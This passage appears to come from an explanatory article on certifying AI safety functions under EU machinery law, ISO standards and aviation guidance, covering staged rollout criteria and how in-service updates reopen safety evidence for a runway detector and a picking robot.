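The exception covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. An independent organisation, called a notified body, then has to assess the safety system. Three versions of the picking cell show where the boundary lies:

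- A vision-language-action model moves the arm, and a gate switch with a conventional controller stops it. The AI performs no safety function, so the exception does not apply.
- A camera network adds extra stops, but the light curtain still stops the robot for everyone. The manufacturer can argue that the network does not ensure the safety function.
- A camera network decides that the approaching object is a trolley and keeps the robot running. If the network counts as self-evolving, the cell needs outside assessment.

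It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network whose weights never change after delivery. Read literally, it does not. But the Regulation justifies outside assessment partly on the grounds that AI depends on data and is opaque, and both are true of a fixed network. A manufacturer who relies on the literal reading therefore takes a legal risk and would be safer asking a notified body early.

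The notified body has little to assess the network against. The European versions of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 contain no method for showing that a network detects people reliably. IBF Solutions reports that the EU's Official Journal listed these versions on 7 September 2026, so a robot that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. The listing is under the old Directive, however, and the presumption will continue under the new Regulation only if the standards are listed there too.

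ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have begun to fill this gap. Their technical report TR 5469, published in 2024, sorts AI technology by how far existing safety standards apply to it. Class I technology fits existing standards. Class II doesn't, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and methods to show that it has them. For Class III, no such methods are known. The report separately grades how much influence the AI has on safety. It sets no requirements, but ISO and IEC intend to provide them in a follow-up specification, TS 22440.

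The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, which includes AI that serves as a safety component in a product that needs outside assessment. Amendments in 2026 postponed these requirements for AI in products to August 2028. They also appear to remove machinery from the Act's direct reach and let the European Commission add AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers would then follow one set of rules instead of two, much as in aviation. The Machinery Regulation still applies from January 2027, so the postponement does not delay outside assessment of a self-evolving safety function.

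American practice depends more on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) does not approve robots before sale and has no specific standard for them. Employers must guard dangerous machines and keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. They usually rely on the national version of ISO 10218. The standard is voluntary, but an inspector may use it to show that a hazard was recognised. The same person-detecting camera could therefore need assessment by a notified body in Germany but no outside assessment in Ohio, unless the customer or insurer asked for one.

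### Introducing a system in stages

Approval doesn't have to mean full use on the first day. A runway detector could go through three stages, with invented but workable criteria:

| Stage | What the detector does | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Records its answers and warnings, while pilots see neither | 30,000 approaches with no unwarned error above 15 metres |
| Limited use | Helps specially trained crews at 20 airports that also have radio landing guidance | Another 30,000 approaches with no such error, and no more false alarms than expected |
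| Wider use | Helps all trained crews within the ODD | Monitoring continues |

The first criterion directly tests the safety case, which assumed that the detector is wrong on 1 in 100 approaches and that the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those errors. Together, these rates give one unwarned error in 10,000 approaches. By the earlier formula, 30,000 independent approaches without an unwarned error support that figure at 95% confidence. Fifty aircraft each making five approaches a day would need four months to complete them.

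Silent running can also expose causes of failure that the detector and monitor share. If 5% of the detector's errors come from wrong coordinates that the monitor also uses, about 18 errors should occur without a warning in 30,000 approaches. The team will see them only if it checks the recordings against a separate survey. Because the pilots don't see the system's output, this stage provides no evidence about how they respond to wrong advice.

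Silent running is less useful for a robot. A vision-language-action model could process the camera images while a conventional program moves the arm, and engineers could compare the two sets of commands. But this is not a closed-loop test, so it doesn't show how the model responds to the results of its own mistakes. The better first stage is to give the model full control in a closed cell with nobody inside. Workers could then load parts through a guarded opening, and later share the space with the robot, with its speed and force limited. Before each step, the integrator might require 300 triggered stops without a failure and a count of how often the arm reached its software boundary.

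Each stage also needs conditions for returning to the previous one. For the detector, a single error without a warning could suspend its use at every airport where the same cause might exist. False alarms need a statistical limit. If the team expects one false alarm in 1,000 approaches, it should see about two in 2,000. At that rate, six or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so six could return the detector to silent running. The team should set these numbers before the stage begins, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain away the sixth alarm.

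EASA wants applicants to explain how they will detect and manage declining performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after a system enters service. For the detector, that means continuing to compare its recordings with surveyed runway positions.

### Updates and learning in service

An update can invalidate part of the safety case even if it makes the detector better on average, and the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that, under EASA's guidance, after any change to the computer that runs the model or to the development environment, the developer must analyze which assurance objectives it has to meet again.

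| Change to the runway detector | Evidence it reopens |
|---|---|
| New display layout | Trials with pilots |
| New processor, same weights | Accuracy, timing and fault tests on the new hardware |
| Retraining with more low-sun images | Data checks, all model tests, the monitor's miss rate, silent running |
| New camera | Nearly everything about the detector, including the training data |
| Use at night | The ODD, the hazard analysis and most of the rest |

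After retraining, the evidence for the monitor needs another review because the new network may make errors unlike the 300 injected earlier. The developer can save time by running the new version in the background alongside the approved one. Pilots keep using the approved version, and engineers examine every landing approach on which the two disagree.

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. Both the FAA and EASA will at first approve only learned AI. If 200 aircraft each adjusted their own detector every night, there would be 73,000 versions a year. Testing each version on 18,445 cases, the number needed to measure its error rate to within one percentage point, would take about 1.3 billion trials. An engineer investigating an incident would also first have to establish which version was running.

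A detector in flight also has no one to supply the right answers. If it learned from its own outputs, it could reinforce an error, and if it learned from what pilots did, it could learn their bad habits. The monitor may not detect the change, because a slow drift can stay below its alarm threshold for months.

Limited adjustment is easier to justify. A picking robot might correct its grip position by up to 5 millimetres as the gripper wears, and engineers can test the robot at both extremes before delivery. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires manufacturers to set limits on safety functions and to prevent learning from changing those limits in a dangerous way. For larger changes, a manufacturer can collect data from all its machines, retrain the model at its own site and release one tested version to every customer.
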